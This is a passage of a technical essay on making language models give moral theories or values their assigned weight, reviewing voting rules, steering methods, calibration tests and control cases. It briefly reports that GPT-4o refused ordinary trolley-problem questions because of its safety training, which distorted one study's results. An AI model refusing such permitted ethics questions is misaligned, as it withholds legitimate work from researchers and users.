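A program can draw from a value profile with exactly the right probabilities, so the model doesn't have to. The model's failure to vary its answers matters more when a view belongs to a group whose members disagree. Jang and colleagues gave gpt-4o a fixed persona and asked it the same survey question 50 times. For 57% of persona-question pairs, the answer never changed. Suppose 70% of a population belongs to a group in which 80% of people choose option A, and 30% to a group in which 20% do. Option A's true support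 is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. If the model always gives each group's majority answer, option A will get 70% even when the groups are drawn correctly.

### Choosing the answer nearest a target

Adams and colleagues move the final choice out of the language model. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, starts with a question, several candidate answers and a target level between 0 and 1 for each attribute. It then works as follows:

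1. For each attribute, the prompt defines the attribute and shows five similar questions with scored answers. The examples cover every possible score level.
2. The model scores all the candidate answers together from 0 to 100, writing a sentence of reasoning before each score. The program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. The program treats each answer's scores as a point in space and selects the answer with the smallest straight-line distance from the target.

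In one version the program averages five sets of scores before measuring the distance.

To test the method, Adams and colleagues adapted two datasets. The first, the Moral Integrity Corpus, contains moral questions from the forum AskReddit with chatbot answers. Three people had annotated each answer with a rule of thumb, the moral foundations the rule involves, and whether the answer agrees with the rule. For each of six foundations (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), Adams and colleagues scored agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and anything else as 0. They then added the three annotators' scores, which gives seven possible levels. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has two answers per prompt, each rated on five levels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The test sets have 336 and 500 questions, respectively. The correct choice is the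 answer whose human labels are closest to the target.

With sampled targets and five samples per question, the accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Model | Target in the prompt | Scoring, then nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

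A random pick between two answers is right half the time, so most of these figures are modest. The prompt did worse as targets included more attributes, and with all five HelpSteer2 attributes it did no better than chance. It also did poorly when the target was low on every attribute, because the models tend to pick answers that score high. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

Scoring is slow because it needs a separate prompt for every attribute. With Llama 3B and no repeated sampling, it took 131 seconds per moral question, compared with 8.2 seconds for the prompt. But the program can store the scores and reuse them for any new target, so changing the profile afterwards takes almost no time.

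A target level is different from a seat share, however. Suppose a user wants care to count for 70% and authority for 30%, and enters those numbers as the target.

| | Care | Authority | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Answer X | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Answer Y | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

The method selects X, but Y shows more care and more respect for authority, so every delegate in a parliament of these two values would vote for Y, whatever the seat shares. The mistake is worse when the target for care is 0, because the program then looks for answers that demonstrate harm, whereas a party with no seats has no influence. The user has to leave an attribute out to give it no influence.

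Adams and colleagues leave importance weights to future work, but their stored scores could support them. One way is to set every target to 1 and minimise the weighted sum of squared shortfalls,

w₁(1 − s₁)² + … + wₙ(1 − sₙ)²,

where sᵢ is an answer's score on attribute i. This is range voting by delegates who mind one large loss more than several small ones. In the earlier three-option example, with scores divided by 10, C would win whenever Theory 1's share is between about 26% and 85%, a much wider band than under ordinary range voting. The same scores could also feed a plurality vote, so a tester could compare several rules without running the model again.

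### A pool of community models

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), an early system, kept the views in separate models. Its six small community models were trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each writes a comment on the user's question, and a larger general model then uses the comments in one of three modes. In the Overton mode, it summarises them all. The other two modes are steerable and distributional.

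In the steerable mode, the larger model picks the comment that best reflects the attribute the user named, then answers with that comment in its prompt. One delegate gets the whole decision, and there is nowhere to enter weights. In the distributional mode, the larger model computes a probability distribution dᵢ over the answers for each comment. The program then combines them as

d = w₁d₁ + … + w₆d₆,

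where the weights are the communities' shares of the population. Drawing an answer from d is proportional chances voting in which a party's members can disagree with one another. In the example with two groups, it would give option A its correct 62%, provided each dᵢ is accurate. Always taking the most probable answer would turn it into a plurality vote.

Feng and colleagues tested the steerable mode by having the model judge whether a given value supports, opposes or could go either way on a situation. With ChatGPT as the larger model, accuracy averaged over the three answers was 68.7%, compared with 55.5% for a prompt that asked for diverse perspectives. The distributional mode reduced the distance between the model's answers and survey results from several countries by 14.9% on average. In the faithfulness check, only 51.2% of the community models' comments showed up in the final response,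 and 33.8% of its sentences came from none of them, so the larger model was adding content of its own, like an extra, unelected member of the parliament.

Setting up the pool takes a lot of work because every community needs a body of text and a trained model. The distributional mode also has to run the larger model once per comment. Adding a delegate is still easier than retraining the larger model. One extra model trained on Asian culture brought the answers 5.2% closer to surveys from Japan and India, and one trained on African culture brought them 6.7% closer to surveys from Nigeria and Kenya.

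### A jury of reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, comes closer to a legislature that votes. A language model proposes several answers, and a jury of reward models, which give answers numerical scores, ranks them. Each juror stands for one person. It scores an answer by combining a few shared dimensions,

R = w₁φ₁ + … + w₆φ₆,

where φ₁ to φ₆ measure the answer's care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and the w's are that person's weights, some of which can be negative. The weights inside a juror describe a mixed creed. The number of jurors of each kind plays the part of seat shares. When people's values change, the system learns new weights for new jurors and leaves the shared dimensions alone.

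Multiplying all of a juror's weights by the same positive number leaves its ranking unchanged. Jurors therefore can't gain influence by caring more, which protects the vote from fanaticism the way a fixed number of seats does. But the jurors don't negotiate, so a compromise can win only if the language model proposed it and the voting rule rewards it.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, after choosing typical weights for each century by hand. The fitted jurors ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way the simulated people would. Juries of 30 then voted on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury had ten jurors from each century, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions.

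On gender equality and on marriage, the mixed jury chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer more often than any other under plurality and instant-runoff voting, although on marriage that answer won in fewer than half of 200 random draws of the jurors. Under Borda count, which awards points by rank, and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, the mixed jury most often chose the 20th-century jury's favourite. The jury had the same mix of centuries each time, so the voting rule alone made the difference. The experiment used three questions and invented voters, so we can't tell from it how often the voting rule would change the result in practice.

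### Five ethical theories as a reward

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses moral views to train another agent. Its system, AMULED, has five delegates, one each for consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. All five are the same language model, but each has a different prompt, which lists a credence of 1 for its own theory and 0 for the other four. Each delegate assigns a probability to every action available in a given situation, and a formula merges the five sets of probabilities into a reward for the agent.

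The formula comes from research on combining sensors. It gives more weight to delegates whose probabilities are close to those of the other delegates, and adjusts for how spread out each delegate's probabilities are. It then takes the weighted average and combines it with itself. For a choice among single actions, this means raising each averaged probability to the fifth power and rescaling.

Suppose four delegates give actions A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the fifth gives 0.2 and 0.8. The fifth delegate is four times as far from the others, on average, as each of them is, so its weight is 1/17, or about 6%, instead of the 20% it would have in an equal parliament. The weighted average for A is 0.765, and the fifth power raises that to 0.997. Protecting minority moral views is a main reason for having a parliament, but this formula discounts them. Discounting outliers makes sense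 for thermometers, because one that disagrees with the others is probably broken, but being in the minority doesn't make a moral view faulty. The formula also doesn't accept a user's own weights, so nobody could enter a 70/30 profile.

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two simple tasks. In one, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk and should soothe crying babies without waking sleeping ones. The trained robot did this almost perfectly, though one trained with a handwritten reward did better. The language model sometimes identified a sleeping baby and generated reasoning against waking it, but moved there anyway. In the other task, a car should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. AMULED rescued more grandmothers than an agent trained on simulated human feedback, but had more collisions than an agent trained only to drive.

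Dubey and colleagues also tried replacing the formula with a majority vote, the highest probability from any delegate, or a plain average. AMULED mostly did best on the ethical goals, except for limiting lane changes. These scores measure success at goals the experimenters chose in advance, not whether each theory had its proper influence.

### Choosing and splitting the delegates

The delegates in these systems are values, people or theories, and the choice affects the outcome even when the overall weights are the same. Suppose every member of a community gives care a weight of 60% and liberty 40%. Option A scores 10 for care and 0 for liberty, option B scores 0 for care and 10 for liberty, and option C scores 7 on both. If the delegates are people, each of them values A at 6, B at 4 and C at 7, so C wins unanimously. If the delegates represent values, 60 care delegates vote for A and 40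 liberty delegates vote for B, so A wins under plurality voting without deals. Each person weighs both values before voting, but a value delegate considers only one, so the value delegates could reach C only by negotiating.

Theories have an advantage over single values, because a theory is supposed to judge an option as a whole. This advantage depends on each delegate having only one theory. AMULED's consequentialist prompt includes both utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being, and ethical egoism, which counts only one's own. These would conflict on many questions, and the language model has to resolve the conflict before its delegate votes.

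The opposite problem is having several delegates for what is really one view. Suppose X and Y start with equal weight, and a user splits X into four nearly identical versions.

| Method | Effect of splitting X |
|---|---|
| All weights in one prompt | Y takes over if the model follows the largest entry; other effects depend on how the model combines the entries |
| One perspective drawn per run | None, if the four versions share X's 50% |
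| Nearest match | Each gap between an answer and X's target counts four times |
| Weighted distributions of Feng and colleagues | None, if the four versions share X's weight |
| Jury of Freedman | None if X keeps half the jurors; X has 80% if each version gets as many jurors as Y |
| AMULED | X's weight rises to about 94% if X and Y are equally decisive |

Freedman's main voting rule, instant-runoff, protects against near-duplicate candidate answers, which language models often produce, but not against near-duplicate jurors. AMULED has the largest distortion because the copies agree with one another, and the formula counts their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

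In a parliament, dividing a party into identical factions with the same total number of seats shouldn't change the decision, unless the rule is My Favourite Theory. A tester can therefore split one entry in a profile, keep its total weight the same, and repeat the questions. If the answers change more than they normally do between runs, the model is responding to how the user wrote the profile as well as to the weights.

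## Testing whether two moral theories get the influence they were assigned

A moral parliament is easiest to predict when one party holds every seat, because it then follows that party's theory under any voting rule and the tester doesn't need to simulate a negotiation. If a language model is told to give one theory all the weight and its answers don't match what the theory implies, it is misrepresenting the theory, and assigning different weights won't correct that. Once the model passes this test, the tester can vary the weights and measure how closely each theory's influence matches the weight it was assigned.

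### One party with every seat

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, gave models one perspective at a time and checked the answers against human data. In their first dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, a scenario such as stealing food to feed orphans comes with a perspective such as the right to life. The model judges whether the perspective supports the act, opposes it or does neither. In the other dataset, OpinionQA, the model predicts the most common answer to a survey question within a demographic group. In most of the methods the model writes a chain of thought, meaning that it sets out its reasoning before it answers. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had the following accuracy:

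| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, with reasoning | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| Training on answers alone | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Training on human-written reasoning | 78.7% | – |
| Training on reasoning written by another model | 76.9% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | 81.1% | 72.3% |

GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 76.5% and 66.3% with only a prompt. Some of its mistakes on Value Kaleidoscope involve the vague label "neither", but even on the cases people had labelled as support or opposition, it scored only 80.7%.

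Errors of this size distort any later test of the weights. Suppose a model gives each of two theories' verdicts correctly 80% of the time, and a program draws one theory per question in proportion to its weight. On dilemmas where the theories give opposite verdicts, the model will give the verdict of a theory with 70% of the weight in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases. The 8-point shortfall comes from the model misrepresenting the theories, since the draw was exact. A tester therefore needs the results at weights of 0% and 100% before interpreting results at the weights in between.

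Zhang, McKeown and Muresan also checked whether the written reasoning led to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the reasoning without knowing the assigned perspective and chose the answer the reasoning seemed to support. On Value Kaleidoscope, its choice matched GPT-4.1's answer in 96.2% of cases, but matched the answer of the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning in only 77.3%. This Llama model was the most accurate delegate, but it often wrote down considerations on both sides, so Claude could not find a clear stance. A delegate for a different perspective could have written the same reasoning.

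In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They wrote scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a government plan for mass surveillance sets security against self-direction. The model answered neutrally, in a role that favours one of the values (a security official), or in a role that opposes it (a civil-rights activist). GPT-4o then rated from 1 to 6 how strongly the model acted on that value in each answer.

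Ten models and ten values gave 100 model-value pairs. In 93 of them, the rating was highest with the supportive role, lowest with the opposing role, and in between with the neutral prompt. Of the other seven, four were ties and three were small reversals. The average gap between the two roles was 2.46 points. In a further test, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were told to treat one value as their supreme principle. The named value ranked first in all 20 pairs, though it had already been first in two of them. Power rose to first from ninth for GPT-5.2 and from last for Qwen3-Max.

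These results show that the answers move in the right direction, but not that they match the role accurately. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a real security official or activist might answer differently. The opposing role pushed the other nine values below the model's average rating across values, but not security. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues asked for criticism of self-direction and universalism, all ten models still evaluated both values neutrally or favourably. A party with no seats should have no influence, but these values may keep some influence that the user did not assign to them.

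*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) provides the best evidence on prompts that give full weight to either utilitarianism or deontology. Xu and Sun asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to decide dilemmas under a Kantian or a utilitarian instruction. A larger model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on each theory, giving credit for applying the theory's standard to the case but not for mentioning its name. In all three models, an instruction that named or defined a theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's. The increase and decrease together came to between 0.75 and 1 point, out of a possible 2. A prompt can therefore move a model's reasons a long way from one theory towards the other.

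### Eleven weights and 495 dilemmas

*Where Paths Split* examines intermediate weights. The user gives utilitarianism a weight α_U and deontology a weight α_D, which sum to 1. The experiment uses eleven values of α_U, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit that GPT-4o Mini had summarised.

For each dilemma, the model gives its verdict and then the one-sentence reason, which has to begin "From a utilitarianism perspective" or "From a deontology perspective". After the words "From a", the model has a probability for the first fragment of each theory's name. If these are p_U and p_D, the measure of utilitarian influence is

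U = p_U / (p_U + p_D).

For instance, if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, U is 0.75. Averaging U over the 495 dilemmas gives one point on the response curve. Counting how often the model names each theory gives almost the same figures.

The calibration error is the average distance between that curve and the assigned weights:

calibration error = (|U₁ − α₁| + … + |U₁₁ − α₁₁|) / 11,

where αₖ is the k-th utilitarian weight and Uₖ is the average influence measured at that weight. An error of zero means that utilitarianism gets exactly its assigned share at every weight.

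### Editing the model's internal states

The method that *Where Paths Split* proposes is a form of activation steering. A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the internal state. Within a layer, components called attention heads gather information from earlier in the text, and a larger set of feed-forward units then processes it. The method looks for branch points, which are layers where the two theories rely on some of the same attention heads but on different feed-forward units. It works in five steps:

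1. For every attention head, train a simple predictor on thousands of labelled moral examples and keep the heads whose output predicts the labels for a theory.
2. For every feed-forward unit, measure how closely its weights line up with the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology" in the model's vocabulary, and keep those that line up best.
3. At each branch point, stop the shared heads from influencing the units that belong only to the unwanted theory.
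4. Run about 14,000 dilemmas with each theory suppressed in turn, record the internal states, and find two directions in them, **u** for utilitarianism and **d** for deontology.
5. While the model writes, adjust its state along these directions to match the user's weights.

Suppressing one theory in step 3 already shifts the model toward the other. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, U averaged 62% with no intervention, 84% with deontology suppressed and 20% with utilitarianism suppressed.

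Step 5 makes the control gradual. Let **h** be the internal state at a branch point. Its scores for utilitarianism and deontology are k(**u**·**h**) and k(**d**·**h**), where the dot product measures how far the state points in a direction and k is a positive constant. The softmax function turns these scores into shares by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The ratio of the deontological share to the utilitarian share is then e raised to the power of the deontological score minus the utilitarian score. For this ratio to equal α_D/α_U, that difference must equal ln(α_D/α_U).

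Write **a** for **d** − **u**. The edit Δ**h** has to satisfy

k **a**·(**h** + Δ**h**) = ln(α_D/α_U).

Many edits would do this. The shortest one moves the state only along **a**, because movement in any other direction has no effect on the difference:

Δ**h** = [ln(α_D/α_U)/k − **a**·**h**] **a** / |**a**|².

Suppose the user wants 70% utilitarianism, k is 1 and **a**·**h** is currently 0.4. The target for **a**·**h** is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so the edit lowers it by 1.25. With equal weights, the target is 0, and the edited state aligns equally with both directions.

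The formula fixes the ratio inside the edited layer, but later layers transform the state, so researchers have to measure the ratio in the output. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so researchers can't use it on models that companies offer only through an interface.

### What happens when the weights are in the prompt

*Where Paths Split* compares its method with a prompt that states the two percentages. Adding the reported deviations to the targets gives the response curves.

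| Utilitarian weight | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | Calibration error, all eleven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, prompt | 99 | 91 | 76 | 37 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 15.1 points |
| Llama-2, steering | 83 | 72 | 62 | 51 | 41 | 29 | 17 | 2.2 points |
| Vicuna, prompt | 100 | 99 | 99 | 89 | 75 | 44 | 23 | 17.4 points |
| Vicuna, steering | 94 | 77 | 57 | 52 | 42 | 32 | 16 | 4.7 points |

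Two other methods edit the states with the same formula, one at a single layer and the other on selected attention heads. Their errors on Llama-2 were about 10 and 11 points. On Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, the third model, the main method's error was 8.6 points. Vicuna needed an extra step before the gradual adjustment, to switch it to whichever theory has more than half the weight.

With the prompt, Llama-2's output depends on the assigned percentages, but mainly on which one is larger. *Where Paths Split* describes the prompt as "largely insensitive" on this model. That description fits the ends of the curve, where lowering the weight from 100% to 80% changes the output by only 1 point, but not the middle. Between weights of 70% and 40%, utilitarian influence falls by 81 points, nearly three times as fast as the weight. The paper's ordering check also counts against insensitivity. It tests, for each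 dilemma, whether U ever falls when the utilitarian weight rises by one step, and on Llama-2 with the prompt the rate of such reversals was 0.000.

A parliament under plurality voting behaves this way. Its response curve is a step at 50%, whereas proportional chances voting gives a diagonal. Leaving out the tie at 50%, Llama-2's prompted curve is on average 4.7 points from the step and 15.3 from the diagonal. The calibration error doesn't show how close the curve is to the step, because it measures only distance from the diagonal. A model that perfectly imitated a plurality parliament would have a calibration error of about 18 points on these eleven weights, worse than either prompted model in the table. A tester should first decide which voting rule the model is meant to follow, then measure the distance from that rule's curve.

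Vicuna fits neither rule so well. Its curve is on average about 15 points from both the diagonal and a step at 50%. Moving the step to a weight of 32%, where the curve crosses the halfway mark, reduces the second distance to about 10. In parliamentary terms, Vicuna acts as if 36 extra utilitarian delegates had joined the 100 that the user appointed, so the two parties are level when the user assigns 32 seats to utilitarianism and 68 to deontology.

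Vicuna's strong initial preference for utilitarianism, which it favoured at 81% with no weights in the prompt, could explain this, but Llama-2 also started out utilitarian, at 62%, and its prompted curve crosses the halfway mark at a weight of about 53%, which suggests a slight bias the other way. The prompt lists deontology's percentage first, and nobody tested whether reversing the order changes the results.

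The wording of the prompt may have produced part of the step. Its tie-break favours the theory with the higher weight, and the answer can name only one theory. A model that follows these instructions and regards most everyday dilemmas as close will name the theory with the higher weight nearly every time. Removing the tie-break and repeating the test at the eleven weights would show how much of the step remains.

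Averaging over dilemmas also hides a possible third explanation, range voting, which chooses the verdict with the highest weighted sum of the theories' scores. Suppose utilitarianism prefers one verdict by *a* points and deontology prefers the other by *b* points. Utilitarianism then wins when its weight is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold is 50% if the stakes are equal, 33% if utilitarianism has twice as much at stake, and 67% if it has half as much. Because the threshold varies between dilemmas, the average over 495 of them rises gradually with the weight. Llama-2's rise from 10% at a weight of 40% to 91% at a weight of 70% would fit range voting if the stakes on the two sides seldom differ by more than a factor of about two.

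Curves for individual dilemmas could distinguish these explanations, but the published averages can't. Under plurality voting, the verdict should become utilitarian at the same weight in every dilemma. With a weighted sum, it should switch at a lower utilitarian weight in dilemmas where the consequences are serious and the breach of duty is minor.

The steered curves are close to the diagonal, but the steered model acts something like proportional chances voting without deals, not a negotiating parliament. In an additional test, *Where Paths Split* asked the steered Llama-2 the same two-option question 495 times, with random sampling switched on. The question was whether rights or overall welfare should take priority in general. At utilitarian weights of 70%, 60% and 30%, the model chose welfare in 73%, 60% and 23% of runs. Since the question never changed, the variation came from chance,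 with each answer following one theory.

### Naming a theory and deciding by it

All these curves measure which theory the model names or which general principle it picks, whereas a moral parliament votes on what to do. *Where Paths Split* collected a verdict on every dilemma but didn't report whether the verdicts changed with the weights.

This gap is more worrying because the model gives its verdict before it reaches "From a" and names a theory. Either theory can often supply a reason for the verdict already given. Xu and Sun give the example of deceiving a friend, which a Kantian may reject because it treats the friend merely as a means, and a utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. On such a dilemma, the named theory could follow the weights perfectly while the verdict never changed.

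Another problem with the steering method is that it selects feed-forward units by how well they line up with the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", and the main measure is the probability of those same words. A change in that measure could therefore reflect vocabulary alone. However, people who read 100 of each model's steered answers judged that the reason matched the named theory in 81% of cases for Llama-2 and 85% for Vicuna. The results on the A-or-B question, which doesn't name the theories, are also some evidence that the edits affect more than vocabulary.

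Xu and Sun found much weaker effects when they scored the reasoning in free text. They built a vector for each theory by subtracting the model's internal state under a neutral instruction from its state under an instruction to apply that theory. Adding the Kantian vector had nearly the same effect on the scores for both theories as adding the utilitarian one, and the two sometimes produced the same answer word for word. The vectors mostly captured what the instructions had in common, a request to apply some ethical theory. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length lay along the direction that separates the two.

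Xu and Sun then tried that separating direction alone, which is similar to the one in *Where Paths Split*. At its natural size, it had about a tenth of a prompt's effect, no more than a random direction had. Larger edits reached between a quarter and four tenths of the prompt's effect before the quality of the answers suffered. This isn't a full replication, because Xu and Sun added their vectors at one layer, or at three in one test, whereas *Where Paths Split* edits every branch point while the model writes. On Llama-2, restricting those edits to the best single layer had raised the calibration error from about 2 points to 10. In another test, Xu and Sun replaced the state at every layer, but only at the last position of the prompt, and achieved at most a tenth of the prompt's effect. Still, the contrast suggests that smooth control over a theory's name may not carry over to the reasoning.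 Prompts have a large effect on the reasoning at full weight but give poor control over the weights in between.

Other studies have found that models' choices don't always match the reasons or values they state. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), neutralising the evidence about one attribute in a hospital scenario changed which attribute the models named as most important more readily than it changed their choices. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) has five recent model families label the ethical theory behind each judgement, and counts changes of label separately from changes of verdict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that ten models ranked values differently in a questionnaire than in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, conformity mattered less for nine of the ten models and benevolence mattered more for all of them.

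To measure decisions directly, a tester can run every dilemma with each theory at 100%, keep the dilemmas on which the two verdicts differ, and record how often the model gives the utilitarian verdict at each intermediate weight. If 100 dilemmas remain, the standard error at a true rate of 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. At a weight of 70%, the expected rate is 100% for a step and 70% for a diagonal, so 100 dilemmas are enough to tell them apart.

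Another approach is to infer the weights from choices that nobody has labelled by theory. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) does this for twelve language models by fitting a statistical model to their clinical decisions, using labels for the values that each option serves. The results depend on those labels but are not very sensitive to errors in them. When the experimenters corrupted 5% of the labels, the inferred weights changed by 2.3 percentage points on average, and when they corrupted 30%, the weights changed by 7.5 points.

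Verdicts can also mislead when a model refuses to answer. GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian than a reasoning model on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, traced the difference to refusals. The question "Should I…?" triggered GPT-4o's safety training, and the missing utilitarian answers looked like a commitment to deontology. With reworded questions, all four models tested mostly gave utilitarian answers. A refusal is an abstention, so a tester should report it separately rather than count it as a vote for the other theory.

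### Whether newer models do the same

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B date from 2023 and are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. No published study appears to have repeated the eleven-weight test for two moral theories on a 2026 model. *VALUEFLOW* comes closest, with prompts that ask for a value at four levels of intensity, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values", but these levels don't divide influence among values the way seat shares do.

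Tests with percentages but no moral content suggest that the step persists. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, repeating each request 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls when the target was 45%, and its rate of "1" answers plotted against p was close to a step at 50%. The other seven models also produced steps.

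Their models often worked out the right proportions but did not act on them. In one problem, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and the evidence favoured gene B over gene A by 60 to 40. All five models that received the problem concluded that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it. Jang and colleagues, who found the same gap in gpt-4o, link the failure to the later stages of training. In the OLMo-2 models, the average distance from the target distribution grew from 0.24 before those stages to 0.44 after the last. If the same mechanism is behind the moral response curves, more thorough assistant training may make the step sharper.

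In Yang and Zhang's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred certain words, such as "sun" over "moon", when the two options had equal probability. When a favourite word's target was 49%, the model never chose it. Vicuna's preference for utilitarianism, by contrast, lasted until the theory's weight fell to about 32%. Either newer models follow the larger number more strictly, or moral preferences are harder to override than preferences between words. Running the moral test on a current model would help decide between these explanations.

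The number of questions in a prompt also affects the answers. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one call, the first followed the usual step and the second often compensated for it. With ten answers per call, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average came close to the diagonal, but the totals varied too little from call to call. At a target of 15%, the models tended to give exactly one "1" in every ten answers. A tester who puts ten dilemmas in one prompt could find that utilitarianism gets its exact share only because the model balances its answers to match the target, regardless of which dilemmas matter most to which theory. Putting each dilemma in a separate conversation prevents this.

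### Decisions that should stay the same

The tests so far have looked for changes, but a good test also includes decisions on which all the delegates agree. If utilitarianism and deontology both condemn an act, moving seats from one to the other should not change the verdict under any voting rule discussed earlier. A model that changes its verdict anyway is reacting to something else in the prompt.

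*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) uses this control. In weight-space programming, a language model proposes changes to a neural network's parameters. Ji's networks are very small and choose between two community workshops. In a conflict case, one workshop was promised to a group and the other would help more people. In an agreement case, the promised workshop would also help more people. After an edit meant to make the number of people helped count for more, choices in the conflict cases should change, while accuracy on the agreement cases should stay within 5 percentage points of its earlier level. The network must also still answer factual questions about which workshop was promised and which helps more people.

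Ji presents every case twice, with the labels A and B swapped. In the strict version of the score, a network gets credit only if it picks the same workshop both times, so that it isn't rewarded for preferring the first option. Random edits of the same size show why the controls are necessary. They almost never made the network choose the larger group reliably, but they lowered its accuracy on the agreement cases from 100% to 91.1%, and it picked the same workshop in both orders only 84.7% of the time.

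The same design works for a value profile in a prompt:

| Verdicts with each theory at 100% | What a change of seats should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both theories condemn the act | Nothing | The model is reacting to the wording or the numbers |
| Both theories permit the act | Nothing | The same |
| The theories disagree | Change the verdict at the weight the voting rule predicts | The model ignores the weights or follows another rule |

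A model's answers can vary between runs, so the tester should repeat each unanimous case at a fixed weight and use that variation as the baseline. In these cases, the model may reasonably name a different theory when the weights change, since the larger party can supply the reason. A score based on which theory the model names would count that as a shift in influence, even though the decision stayed the same.

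One of Ji's edits shows that passing the unanimity control isn't enough. Ji copied the parameters that the network used for the question "Which option helps more people?" into the place it used for "Which option should the group choose?". The network then chose the larger group in 100% of conflicts, up from 0%, and every control stayed at 100%. But it was now answering the first question instead of weighing numbers against promises. When Ji scored the same answers against a policy of keeping a promise unless the other workshop helped at least three more people, the edited network had broken the promise in every case where the policy required keeping it.

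A model given 70% utilitarianism could take a similar shortcut by reporting the utilitarian verdict every time. It would pass the unanimity control, because both theories give the same verdict in those cases. To catch this, the tester needs conflicts with different stakes, including some where little is at stake for utilitarianism and a great deal for deontology. Plurality voting would still select the utilitarian option in those conflicts, but range voting might not.

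Ji's other main experiment actually changes how a network weighs promises against the number of people helped. Each workshop's score is the number of people it helps plus a bonus if it was promised help, with a larger bonus for a formal pledge. The trained bonuses were about 12 for a promise and 24 for a pledge, so the network kept both in nearly every case. Ji lowered them to 2.5 and 4.5, so the network should now break an ordinary promise to help three or more extra people, and a formal pledge to help five or more.

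| Strict success rate | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a promise when the gap is 1–2 people | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Breaks a promise when the gap is 3–6 | 8.3% | 100% |
| Keeps a pledge when the gap is 1–4 | 100% | 100% |
| Breaks a pledge when the gap is 5–6 | 0% | 83.3% |

Accuracy on the agreement cases stayed at 98.6%. The remaining errors with pledges occurred because the network misread the number of people, sometimes confusing it with a room number, and not because of the bonuses. With a language model too, a tester could ask factual questions alongside each dilemma to distinguish this kind of mistake from a wrong weight.

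## Testing several values at once

When a profile contains only two theories, one gains whatever influence the other loses, so a single response curve describes the result. A third theory complicates this. Suppose a parliament decides by majority, and party A has 51 seats, B has 29 and C has 20. A wins every vote. If the user moves five seats from A to B, leaving 46, 34 and 20, any two parties can outvote the third. C now has as much power as A or B, although it gained no seats. Under proportional chances voting, C's influence would have stayed at 20%.

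A shift in a third view's influence is therefore an error only if the voting rule doesn't predict it. Language models also produce such shifts for reasons unrelated to voting. Some values usually appear together in their training text, and training leaves the models with leanings that the user never assigned.

### Thirty-two values on ten models

*VALUEFLOW* measures how strongly a model's answers express a value when the prompt sets that value's intensity. It covers 32 values, of which twelve are from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values (such as benevolence, power and hedonism), six are moral foundations, seven are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, and seven are groups of human rights. The prompt describes a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of these (coded +2, +1, −1 and −2), and the model answers as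 that person.

The 500 questions come in equal numbers from five datasets, which include opinion surveys and moral dilemmas. One question is whether to give a large sum to charity or keep it for a luxury the person has been saving for.

Scoring the answers is harder than it sounds. When several language models rated the same texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it), their ratings had opposite signs in 48% of cases. Models agree more about which of two texts supports a value more strongly, so *VALUEFLOW* scores by ranking:

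1. For each value, five models compare thousands of texts in pairs.
2. A statistical model finds the scores that best explain those comparisons, on a scale from −10 to +10. These texts become the reference set.
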